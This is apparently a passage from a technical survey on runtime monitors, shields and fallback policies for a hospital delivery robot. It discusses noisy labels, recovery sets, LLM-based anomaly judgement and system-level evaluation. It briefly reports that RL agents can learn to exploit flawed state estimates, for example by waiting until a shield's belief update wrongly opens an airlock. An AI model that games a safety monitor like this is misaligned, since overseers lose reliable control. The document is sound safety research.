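The hospital automaton has three states, so there are only seven possible sets and a program can work out all the updates in advance. However, the sets can become too large to be useful. If the camera also supplied *ward*, two suspect steps would be enough to make all three states possible. The bad state would then stay in the set for good, because the automaton can't leave that state. Facts about the building prevent some of this growth. For example, the map can rule out a spill at the junction. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) finds that stated assumptions about a run make verdicts more precise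 when inputs are missing.

The effect of an error also depends on its kind. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error in a record of events. An event can be missing, repeated, swapped with its neighbour or replaced by a different event. Repetition is harmless in the hospital, because two *wet* labels in a row lead to the same state as one. The other three can each leave the automaton in the wrong state, and a detector's mistake is a replacement.

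### Tracking a probability

The set treats a one-in-a-thousand possibility like an even chance. The second remedy keeps a probability b(q) for each automaton state, much as the interval-belief shield did for physical situations. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use an update that takes the detector's error rates into account. After a report o, the new probability of state q′ is proportional to

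Σ b(q) P(ℓ | q) P(o | ℓ), summed over all q and ℓ with δ(q, ℓ) = q′

Here P(ℓ | q) is how often label ℓ is true when the automaton is in state q, and P(o | ℓ) is how often the detector reports o when ℓ is true. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each stretch of corridor is wet on one trip in 20, and the detector has the error rates used earlier. On stone, it misses one spill in five, so if it reports nothing on the first stretch, the probability that the automaton is in q1 is about 0.011. If it also reports nothing on the second stretch, the probability rises to 0.011 + 0.989 × 0.011 ≈ 0.022, because there may be a spill there too. The table compares this with the result for the home miss rate of 0.5 per cent and with a calculation that ignores the camera.

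| Step | q1 with home error rates | q1 with stone error rates | q1 without the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First stretch | 0.03% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 2. Second stretch | 0.06% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 3. Junction | 0.06% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 4. Mat, sensor reports *dry* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a permission threshold of 0.999, the shield would open the airlock at step 3 only under the home error rates. But when the alarm sounds, nobody has measured the error rates for stone. The last column avoids this problem because it needs only the frequency of spills. It is a cautious choice unless spills are more common in the new building or the detector now reports water more often on dry floors than on wet ones.

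The last column applies an idea from *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011). To save computing time, the paper's monitor skips some events and marks each omission as a gap. It fills the gaps using a hidden Markov model, in which each unseen state of the system has its own probabilities for the next state and for the event it produces. The algorithm computes the joint probability of the system's state and the state of the rule's automaton. A recorded event moves the automaton as usual. At a gap, the algorithm spreads the probability over all the automaton states that the missing event could lead to, according to how likely each event is.

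They tested this on simulated commands to a Mars rover, with the rule that each command must succeed without failing first. They used half of the 200 runs to fit the model and half to test it. With 47 per cent of the events missing, the estimated share of runs that obeyed the rule differed from the true share by about 2 percentage points on average. When they checked the remaining events as if nothing were missing, the average difference was 31 points.

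The test was easier than the hospital's problem because the algorithm was given the locations of the gaps, the researchers used the complete records to match each gap to the right command, and the model came from the same simulator as the test runs. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adds that such methods do not produce a conservative estimate of risk. They can also be slow. In *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), a follow-up to the rover study, state estimation often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events.

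### Many looks at the same floor

Both calculations for the corridor used one report per stretch, although the camera takes many frames of each. Adding more frames can make the probabilities badly wrong. Li and colleagues show how in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, which compares three ways of estimating an automaton's state:

- The **naive** method rounds each label to true or false and moves the automaton accordingly.
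- **Independent belief updating** (IBU) keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates it with the probability of each label at every step.
- **Temporal dependency modelling** (TDM) uses a model that predicts the automaton's state directly from the whole history.

When their mining robot digs at a cell that has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, IBU puts the probability that the robot has gold at 0.3. If the robot digs there again, IBU raises the probability to 0.51, and after k attempts to 1 − 0.7^k, because it treats each attempt as an independent chance of finding gold. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the probability should stay at 0.3 however many times the robot digs there.

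In the hospital, the same mistake could open the airlock. Suppose a robot with wet wheels waits at the junction, and the detector gives *dry* a probability of 0.1 in every frame. Under IBU, the probability that the wheels are still wet falls to 0.9^k after k frames. After 66 frames, or less than seven seconds, it is below 0.001, and a shield with a threshold of 0.999 opens the airlock even though the wheels have not dried.

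IBU also can't use later evidence about an earlier step. If a cleaner confirms the corridor was dry all along, the probability of q1 should drop to zero, but the update can't undo a move it has already counted. The shield would have to replay the log with the corrected label.

Li and colleagues trained agents with each method in four simulated tasks. In three of them, the labels or state estimates came from neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. The table shows the behaviour the agents learned in three of the four tasks.

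| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver gold to a depot | Digs up worthless ore and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen and leave the house | Cleans the kitchen | Stays outside the kitchen | Cleans the kitchen |

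The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method rounds the probability of a violation down to zero. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start. IBU counts this chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside the kitchen it gives each chore a 98 per cent probability of being done.

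In all four tasks, TDM did almost as well as an agent that had the true labels. It also predicted the automaton's state most accurately on a fixed set of test runs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated pedestrian crossing. Rebuilding the history from single-step predictions gave tighter safety bounds over short periods, but predicting the quantity for the whole period gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones.

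TDM is harder to use in a new building. It needs training runs labelled with the true states of one automaton, and Li and colleagues warn that it may do badly when some transitions are rare in the data. A network trained on vinyl floors could also fail on stone at the same time as the detector. A simpler correction is to update the probability only once for each stretch of floor, as Li and colleagues did for each cell in the mining task. The formula from *RM-VLM* needs the same correction because it also assumes a fresh label at every step.

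### Reward machines and safety automata

Li and colleagues worked with reward machines, so their results only partly apply to a shield. The machines in Parac and colleagues' work have an accepting state for a completed task and a rejecting state for a failure that the agent can't undo. The safety automaton has a bad state that resembles the rejecting state, but it has no accepting state, so the robot never reaches a point where errors stop mattering.

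An agent with a reward machine tries to earn a high average reward. In the driving task, running a red light costs a penalty that the agent pays on returning home, so it can weigh a small chance of the penalty against a faster trip. But a shield has to keep the probability of a bad state below a limit, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy as an average over all steps, so a state estimate could score well and still be wrong in the few steps before the airlock, where the shield most depends on it.

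Good performance after training can hide a bad state estimate, and an agent can also learn to exploit one. In the fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour. All three methods produced good agents, although only TDM estimated the state well on random runs. Li and colleagues think the agents using the other two methods learned to drive closer to the pillars, where the labels were clearer. The kitchen agent, by contrast, settled into a routine that made its estimate worse. An agent trained behind a shield that uses IBU could likewise learn to wait seven seconds for the airlock to open.

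### What the fallback should assume

At handover, the fallback should assume that the automaton may be in any state that some labelling of the suspect steps could have led to, and take only actions that are acceptable in all of those states. If the log doesn't go back far enough, the fallback should assume that the automaton may be in any state except the bad one.

In the hospital example, the fallback assumes the automaton is in q1, because any action the shield permits in q1 is also permitted in q0. Other automata may have no single most restrictive state. Suppose a robot carries either a sterile tray, which it must keep out of the waste corridor, or a used tray, which it must keep out of the clean corridor. If the tray type is uncertain, the fallback must block both corridors, so the robot has to wait.

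If the automaton may already be in the bad state, the fallback should plan only for the other possible states and report to staff that the robot may have broken the rule. No action is acceptable from the bad state, so including it would leave the fallback with no acceptable action.

Assuming the worst state leads to unnecessary stops because the assumption is usually false. With two stretches of corridor that are each wet on one trip in 20, the wheels are dry on about nine trips in ten. At the earlier rate of one false interruption every three hours and 20 minutes, a robot that runs day and night would stop unnecessarily about seven times a day. If each stop takes a member of staff ten minutes, that is more than an hour of staff time a day. On a real stone floor, however, a robot that trusted two reports of nothing would have wet wheels about 2 per cent of the time, roughly 200 times the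 hospital's limit for wet entries. With the moisture sensor in the mat, doubt about the wheels would require only two extra moves, but the camera's next label would be no more reliable.

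## Designing a fallback that does not need the failed labels

After an alarm, the fallback policy may use only information that remains reliable when the detector fails. For the hospital robot, this includes its position, the map, its wheel sensors, the moisture sensor in the mat and the set of automaton states consistent with the log. It excludes the camera's *wet* and *dry* labels and everything the robot computes from them.

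Designers can easily make a fallback depend on the failed labels by accident. A fallback often starts with a judgement about what has just gone wrong, and that judgement may come from the perception system that failed.

### A fallback that relied on failed perception

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports from investigators whom Cruise hired. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again towards the side of the road and dragged her for about six metres.

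The taxi's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The taxi pulled over because its software had classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise gives the same cause in its statement. The trade publication Carrier Management (2024) reports that the taxi could have made an emergency stop where it was. The choice between stopping and pulling over therefore depended on the perception system just after it had lost track of the pedestrian.

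A different source of information, wheel slip, limited the harm. When one of the front wheels began to slip, the taxi entered a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Otherwise, it might have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 metres. In its recall notice for 950 vehicles, NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, said the collision detection subsystem could wrongly make a vehicle move to the roadside after a crash.

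### Recovery sets and recovery policies

The taxi should have stayed where it was, but stopping at once is not always safe. A drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air, and Sena Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. Stopping in the airlock would break the hospital robot's rules even if its wheels were dry.

In the work that included the taxiing test, Sinha and colleagues define the places where a robot can safely stay. Let x be the robot's full state, f the function that gives its next state, w a disturbance such as wind, and g(x) the measurement that stays accurate when perception fails. A recovery policy π_R chooses actions using g(x) alone. A set X_R of safe states is a recovery set under this policy if

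f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every possible w

A robot that starts in the set and follows the recovery policy never leaves it. The simplest example in the paper is a landed drone, whose recovery policy is to keep the motors off. This policy avoids collisions in the air without an obstacle detector.

For the hospital robot, x is a pair of a place and an automaton state, g(x) is the place, and the recovery policy is to wait. The junction belongs to the recovery set in both q0 and q1, because a robot that waits there carries no water into the ward. A parking bay just inside the ward would belong to the set only in q0, because a robot with wet wheels would already have broken the rule on the way in. The robot can wait without knowing its automaton state, but the fallback has to take it somewhere that is safe in every state it might be in.

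Practical limits can shrink a recovery set. A robot whose battery lasts four hours can wait safely at the junction only if staff arrive within that time or there is a charger. If the junction has room for one robot, a second robot can't count on waiting there.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

A recovery set is useful only if the robot can still reach it after the alarm. Sinha and colleagues ensure this with model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

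1. At each step, compute a normal plan that pursues the task and a fallback plan that uses only the reliable measurement.
2. Require the fallback plan to stay within the safety limits and reach the recovery set within T + 1 steps. It must do so for every possible disturbance and every perception error up to a chosen tolerance.
3. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and carry out that action.
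4. If there is no alarm, return to step 1. If there is one, carry out the rest of the latest fallback plan and then follow the recovery policy.

The two plans share their first action, so each action the robot takes before an alarm is also the first step of a complete fallback plan. If the alarm sounds next, the robot continues with the second step of that plan. If it doesn't, the rest of that plan followed by the recovery policy is still a valid fallback, so the planner always has at least one solution.

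At the junction in q0, the hospital robot is allowed to enter the airlock because the fallback plan "airlock, ward, parking bay" begins with that move. In q1, the same plan would bring water into the ward. Every valid fallback there begins with waiting or going to the mat, so the robot is not allowed to enter the airlock.

The theorem in the paper guarantees that the robot stays within its safety limits permanently, however bad perception becomes after the alarm. It requires the planner to find a fallback at the start and the monitor to raise no alarm at the first step. It also requires the perception error to stay within the tolerance at every step before the alarm, so a fault may coincide with the alarm but not precede it. The missed spill breaks this last condition. The robot reaches the junction in q0 by mistake, the plan through the airlock appears valid, and an alarm in the airlock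 sends the robot to the parking bay with wet wheels. Calibrating the alarm threshold makes late alarms rarer but can't rule them out.

The designer chooses the tolerance. A narrow tolerance triggers the fallback more often, while a wide one makes normal operation more cautious because every fallback plan has to allow for larger errors.

The plan also needs enough steps to reach a place where the robot can stop. Suppose the corridor includes a four-metre fire door zone where the robot must not stop, and the robot travels at one metre per second. A planner that plans three seconds ahead will never find a fallback that reaches the far side, so the robot will wait in front of the zone forever. If the planner plans six seconds ahead, the robot can cross.

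### Two simulated drones

Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the planner on a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane. Internal sensors measure its tilt and velocity, and a camera system estimates its position. Normally, the estimate lies within a 10-centimetre-wide box around the true position. After the camera system fails, the simulation replaces each coordinate with a random number between −10 and 10. The drone has a perfect failure monitor in both simulations, so the simulations test the planning but not the failure detection.

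In the first simulation, the drone tries to land using its camera, which fails after 1.5 seconds. The recovery set consists of states in which the drone is high enough to fly away. The recovery policy keeps the drone level and climbing slightly, which requires no knowledge of its position. With the fallback planner, the drone breaks off the landing and climbs into open space. It crashes with an ordinary robust planner, which assumes that position errors always stay small.

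In the second, the drone has to fly to a point in the air without leaving a bounded area. Without its camera it can't tell where the boundary is, so it can't safely fly on and has to land. A two-metre-wide strip of ground between the start and the goal represents a busy road, where the drone must not land. The recovery set therefore has two separate parts, one on each side of the road. The drone keeps a landing on the near side within reach, slows down as it approaches the road, and crosses only after the planner has found a path to a landing on the far side.

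For comparison, another drone flew normally and computed a fallback only after the fault, from its last good position estimate. When its camera failed, it could no longer reach either side of the road and came down on it. It had the same perfect alarm and an accurate last position, but it had already flown to a point from which no safe landing was possible.

These demonstrations are single runs, so they don't provide a failure rate. The second simulation also needed a rule that triggers the fallback whenever the planner fails, because the tolerated position error could make a landed drone appear to be outside the recovery set, and the planner might then find no solution.

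### Shields with a backup policy

A shield can keep a fallback available without planning the agent's normal route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup policy and a set of states that the policy never leaves once inside. At each step, the shield checks whether the backup policy could take over after the agent's preferred action and return the system to that set within N steps, without leaving the safe states on the way. If it could, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. A larger N gives the agent more freedom but takes more computation.

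The shield learns a model of the system's dynamics from experience, using Gaussian processes that predict the next state as a bell curve whose width reflects the uncertainty. Because these predictions are probabilistic, the shield lets the agent act only if the probability that recovery would fail is at most a tolerance ε_t. Over a whole run, the probability of leaving the safe states is at most the sum of these tolerances.

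Because the tolerances add up over the steps, a long run needs a very small tolerance per step. Over the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute delivery, a tolerance of 0.0001 per step gives a bound of 60 per cent, and lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires a tolerance of about one in 60 million per step. The shield can compute such small probabilities without extra computation because it uses a formula instead of random samples. But the formula approximates the predictions as bell curves, which can be badly wrong about such rare events even when they fit well near the middle of the distribution.

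A bigger obstacle for the hospital is that Goodall and Belardinelli assume the system observes its state with small random noise of a known size. Both the check and the backup policy use this observed state, so both would use the wrong state if the sensors missed a spill. The hospital could adapt the method to run the check on the robot's position and every state the automaton might be in, and use a backup policy that needs only the position.

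### Waiting for a slower judgement

Some alarms need no response, and others require a choice between several fallbacks. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both cases with a system called AESOP. Its fast check uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a vector, then compares that vector with those from earlier normal operation. If none are similar, the check raises an alarm, and a larger, slower language model decides whether to continue and, if not, which recovery set to go to.

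The larger model takes time to answer, and a moving drone could lose the ability to reach some recovery sets while it waits. AESOP's planner therefore keeps a path to each available recovery set and requires all these paths to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the answer may take. This usually slows the drone down. If the answer arrives in time, the drone can reach whichever of these sets the model chooses.

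Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated drone deliveries. AESOP reached the chosen landing place every time. The 2023 planner, which keeps a fallback within reach but doesn't allow for the wait, reached it 23 per cent of the time, and a planner that looked for a route only after detecting the danger reached it 15 per cent of the time.

The simulation assumed the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed real requests sent from a drone's onboard computer, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason step by step, and a smaller model took about three. The drone would travel about 47 metres in 19 seconds at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, and the simulated plans covered only four seconds. Newer models may be faster, but a designer still needs a default choice for when the network is down.

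The judgement can also be wrong. On written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning failed to call for a fallback in 11 per cent of the dangerous cases and called for one in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The bigger weakness for the hospital is that the model reads a description generated from a camera image. It might reason well about a burst pipe or a fallen ceiling tile, but if the description calls a wet floor dry, it has no basis for calling for a fallback.

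### Comparing the options

A language model can only choose among fallbacks that the designer has prepared. The table compares six for the hospital robot.

| Fallback | What it requires | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A place where standing still is safe | Junction | Airlock, fire door zone |
| Retreat | A way back that is known to be clear | Corridor before the junction | Airlock with one-way doors |
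| Slow down | Time before the next irreversible move | Approach to the junction | Airlock, because slow wheels are still wet |
| Take another reading | A sensor that doesn't share the fault | Mat with a moisture sensor | Second camera in the same light |
| Ask a person | A safe place to wait and someone who is free | Junction on a quiet day | Many robots asking at once |
| Assume the worst value of each doubtful label | An action that is acceptable in every case | Route over the mat | Rules that conflict when every hazard is present |

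Slowing down only gives the robot more time, so it has to be followed by one of the other fallbacks. To retreat safely, the robot has to know that nobody has stepped behind it since it passed.

Sena Ferreira and colleagues describe several ways of getting a better reading. Software can remove haze or noise from an image if the system can identify what spoiled it. A higher-resolution sensor that is too slow or uses too much power to run constantly can examine the doubtful spot. The system can also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell a car from a truck. The hospital robot could report "wet or shiny", which the shield would treat as wet. However, if the detector never learned to recognise an object, they advise against any response that depends on getting a better estimate.

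The last option in the table keeps the robot working by sending it over the mat on every delivery. The worst value depends on the proposition (true for *wet*, false for *dry*). With several doubtful propositions, the shield may have to check every combination of values, or 1,024 for ten propositions.

Assuming the worst about every label can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose one rule requires the robot to clear a doorway when a bed is coming up behind it, and another forbids it to move when a person is standing in front. If the camera can't be trusted to detect either one, the shield assumes both are present, so the robot may neither stay nor move. The designer can avoid this by keeping the robot out of the doorway unless a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, shows that the way ahead is clear.

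For the hospital, a sensible fallback is to assume the worst and use the mat or, if the mat is out of order, to wait at the junction and call staff from there.

### When many robots ask for help at once

Handing control to a person works only if the robot can wait for an answer. Sena Ferreira and colleagues warn that such a handover is dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction. After the Cruise collision, remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that a vehicle should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if that blocks the road. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that made them move off so quickly.

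Waiting also causes problems when many vehicles do it together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent many requests for confirmation at once. A company that plans its remote staff around the average number of requests will have too few people when one event affects the whole fleet.

Suppose a hospital has ten robots, each falsely interrupted once every three hours and 20 minutes, and one technician who needs three minutes to clear each interruption. This takes an average of nine minutes of the technician's time per hour. If the cleaners change the floor polish overnight, all ten robots may raise the alarm at the start of the morning shift, and the last one will wait half an hour before it can move again. If each robot then stops three times an hour on the new polish, the technician receives 30 requests an hour and can answer only 20, so the queue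 keeps growing.

More staff would help, and so would a fallback that works without them. If the robots switch to the route over the mat by themselves, the technician can investigate the polish once instead of answering every alarm. The hospital also needs enough waiting places for all ten robots, or those that arrive later will block the corridor.

### Returning control

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield can return control to the agent at the next step if the agent's action passes the check again. This is reasonable when the danger comes from the robot's position or speed, which the robot can measure. When the danger comes from the detector, a return to normal monitor scores is weak evidence that the labels are right again, because a confidently wrong label can also produce a normal score.

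The evidence needed to trust the detector again depends on what caused the alarm. If staff wipe condensation off the lens, a few test images of known wet and dry surfaces may be enough to show that the camera works as before. If the cause is a new kind of floor, the hospital has to measure the detector's error rates on that floor. Until then, the robot can continue on the route over the mat.

Before the shield takes over again, the robot should also visit the mat, so that a reliable *dry* label determines the automaton's state. The handover should happen where a fallback is still possible, ideally inside the recovery set.

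If the same threshold starts and ends the fallback, control can switch back and forth several times a second. With a threshold of 0.55, scores that alternate between 0.54 and 0.56 would change the controller at every frame. The agent needs only one brief return to control to enter the airlock, and the fallback can't bring the robot back out. Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for ending the fallback than for starting it. The hospital might start the fallback at 0.55 but require the score to stay below 0.40 for a minute before the agent resumes control.

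However, a minute of low scores is weak evidence if the robot is standing still, because all 600 frames may show the same patch of floor. A supervised trip along the corridor would give better evidence. The hospital could also limit the number of automatic returns, for instance by requiring a technician's approval after the second alarm in a shift.

AESOP returns to normal operation if the language model judges the unusual scene harmless. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone can reach the recovery set the model chooses, but not that the model is correct when it judges a scene harmless.

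In the 2023 method, once the alarm sounds, the fallback stays in control until the run ends. Sinha and colleagues say that allowing a switch back would require a more complex statistical analysis. Their bound on missed faults is based on the first fault in each recorded run, because the fallback took over at that point and no run includes a second fault after a return to normal. The scores at later faults could be quite different.

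Even if every resumed stretch kept to a 5 per cent limit on missed faults, the chance of missing at least one would grow with each stretch. Over ten resumed stretches, with a fault in each and independent misses, the robot would miss at least one fault about 40 per cent of the time. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a resumed stretch treated as a new run, because all the taxiing runs began in clear weather, whereas a resumed run would begin shortly after a fault, perhaps still in the rain. To extend the guarantee to resumed deliveries, the hospital would have to record runs that begin the same way, with the same checks before each restart, and calibrate the monitor on those.

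## Testing the monitor, shield and fallback together

The hospital cares about how often water reaches the ward and how many deliveries arrive. To find out whether the robot has become safer, engineers have to run the monitor, shield and fallback together and count both. Calibration limits how often the monitor misses a fault, but a good detection score doesn't determine either count. An alarm in the airlock counts as a detection even though the robot can no longer stop, and one false alarm early in a trip can prevent the whole delivery.

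### Three measures for the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such a test. They score each run twice. The safety return S falls when there is an accident, and the mission return M rises as the system makes progress with its task. With S and M as averages over all runs, the measures are

safety gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it)

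residual hazard = S(with a perfect detector) − S(with the monitor)

availability cost = M(without the monitor) − M(with it)

Suppose a hospital sends its robot on the same 1,000 deliveries with and without the monitor. The hospital subtracts one safety point for each wet entry and gives one mission point for each arrival. The monitor reduces wet entries from 20 to 6, but 60 fewer deliveries arrive. The safety gain is then 0.014 per delivery, the residual hazard 0.006 and the availability cost 0.06. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to 0.02, the robot's hazard without the monitor.

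Sena Ferreira and colleagues describe this kind of replay as a way to count the accidents a monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions. A set of recorded images can't replace it, because the fallback changes where the robot goes and therefore what the camera captures next.

The difference can be large. Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a car with an automatic brake as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of it. Their monitor raised an alarm if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

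| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Image by image, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little loss of driving. In the simulated street, it prevented only half of the accidents and took away 80 per cent of the driving time. The loss was so much larger there because an alarm ended the run, so one false alarm in an early frame removed all the driving that would have followed. The accident figures come from only about eight accidents, four of which the monitor prevented, and they overstate its benefit because the simulated car stopped instantly.

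A false alarm can make a system less safe. In the same paper, a drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, and a monitor checks each candidate site for roads and buildings. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when each candidate was scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone would finally come down. If the monitor rejects every good site, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, so on some images the monitor made the drone less safe. The hospital robot would face the same problem if a false alarm made it stop in front of a fire exit.

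### Did the alarm come in time?

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher et al., 2024) examines how OOD detection affects the safety of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. In its training environment, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and had no critical events, meaning that the box never fell from more than 10 centimetres or onto the floor. The researchers then ran the same agent 100 times in each of five altered versions of the environment.

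They compared three monitors, each with its own definition of "unknown":

- A nearest-neighbour monitor treats a state as unknown if it lies far from every state in the training runs.
- A sequence monitor predicts several steps ahead with a recurrent network, and treats a stretch of movement as unknown if the prediction is poor.
- PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models described earlier, treats a transition as unknown if the arm or box responds differently from its predictions.

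Under a fourth definition, in which every step in a changed environment counts as unknown, the three monitors performed about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

The researchers worked out how early an alarm would have to come. They replayed each run that ended in a fall, freezing the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until freezing prevented it. On average, they had to freeze the arm between 10 and 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. They set each monitor's threshold so that 99 per cent of steps in normal validation runs passed without an alarm, and counted an alarm as successful if it came early enough for freezing to prevent the fall.

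| Change | Falls in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing | Caught in time: nearest neighbour | Caught in time: sequence | Caught in time: PEDM | PEDM false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% | 52% |
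| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% | 100% |

Across the five changes, the monitors caught an average of 52, 55 and 65 per cent of the falls in time, with average false-positive rates of 85, 84 and 81 per cent. From its percentages, PEDM caught about 122 of the 198 falls in time. The monitors would therefore have made the arm safer, mostly by stopping it whenever anything had changed.

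The best monitor depended on the change. A box near the edge of the table is an unusual state, so the nearest-neighbour monitor flagged it at once. A heavy box looks normal until the arm lifts it, and only PEDM checks how the box responds. A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. All three monitors scored at least 0.97 on the sphere, but the nearest-neighbour and sequence monitors often raised the alarm only after the sphere had fallen.

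The definition also determines what counts as a false alarm. If the arm carries a large box safely to its target, an alarm is correct if "unknown" means "changed" and false if it means "about to cause harm". PEDM raised alarms at the same rate, 98 per cent, whether or not the large box fell, so it detected the change almost perfectly but gave no indication of which runs were dangerous. That may be acceptable to a hospital that wants to leave the competence region as soon as the floor changes, but it would be a serious problem for one that needs its deliveries.

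The fallback, freezing the arm, could not have prevented 41 of the moving box's 68 falls at any step, presumably because a box that slides by itself can leave the table without the arm pushing it. Even a perfect monitor would not have prevented those falls without a better fallback.

The counts may still be somewhat optimistic because the researchers didn't connect the monitors to the fallback. They compared alarm times with the last step at which freezing worked, so an alarm much earlier than that step counted as a success, even though freezing at the time of the alarm might have failed.

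Some failures raise no alarm. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, a simulated warehouse vehicle drove among green obstacles after training with blue and dark red ones. An autoencoder trained on the old obstacles supplied the uncertainty score. Over about 70 runs, few harmless runs ended with a high score, but several crashes ended with a low one. The researchers scored only the final state of each run, so even the high scores don't show that an alarm would have come in time. Their autoencoder also failed to reproduce the floor's texture completely. They considered this minor in their warehouse but said it would need investigation if the floor could have oil or large cracks, and the same concern applies to a robot whose safety rule involves wet floors.

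### Replacing the camera with a table

Replays need a simulator that produces realistic images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for one by replacing the camera and the perception network with a table of error rates. The paper analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

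They ran the perception network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer in each true situation. These counts form a confusion matrix, and dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. The table shows these probabilities for the aircraft's heading. The figures in brackets cover only the images that passed a runtime guard.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
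|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% (72.7%) | 30.4% (25.0%) | 2.1% (2.3%) |
| Left | 4.3% (4.5%) | 95.7% (95.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| Right | 37.7% (32.0%) | 10.7% (4.8%) | 51.6% (63.2%) |

A second matrix covers the sideways position. The matrices, the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves together form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a model checker then computes the exact probability, within this chain, that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

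Two perception errors at the start of a run can cause a failure. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. If the network mislabels its heading as left, the controller turns it right. If the network makes the same error again, the controller turns it further right, past the limit. Multiplying through both matrices for the first two moves gives a probability of turning too far of about 1.0 per cent without the guard and about 0.4 per cent with it.

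The guard consists of rules about the network's internal values. A program extracted them from 5,554 other images by looking for patterns that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than one metre or five degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After discarding ten images in a row, the system aborts or enters a safe mode.

The guard let through 82.1 per cent of the images. Accuracy rose only from 62.4 to 65.8 per cent for position and from 70.0 to 76 per cent for heading, but the guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. The probability of an abort over four steps was on the order of one in a million, which Păsăreanu and colleagues take as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

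That last figure depends on the model's doubtful assumption that every new image has an 82.1 per cent chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. If a dirty lens or low sun makes one image fail, the next nine will probably fail too. In the extreme case where all ten images pass or fail together, the system would abort at 17.9 per cent of its readings.

The error rates are also uncertain. The researchers used a second program to compute confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but it didn't finish within two hours for runs longer than four steps. The ordinary calculation took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps.

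Both calculations have a more basic limit because they assume that the test images represent the conditions in operation and that those conditions don't change, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state. A matrix measured on clear mornings doesn't give the error rates in rain, and a more powerful model checker can't correct the resulting probability. The hospital can use the method for a building where it has measured the matrix, but for any other building it can only assume error rates and calculate how bad the result would be.

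### The residual risk for the hospital robot

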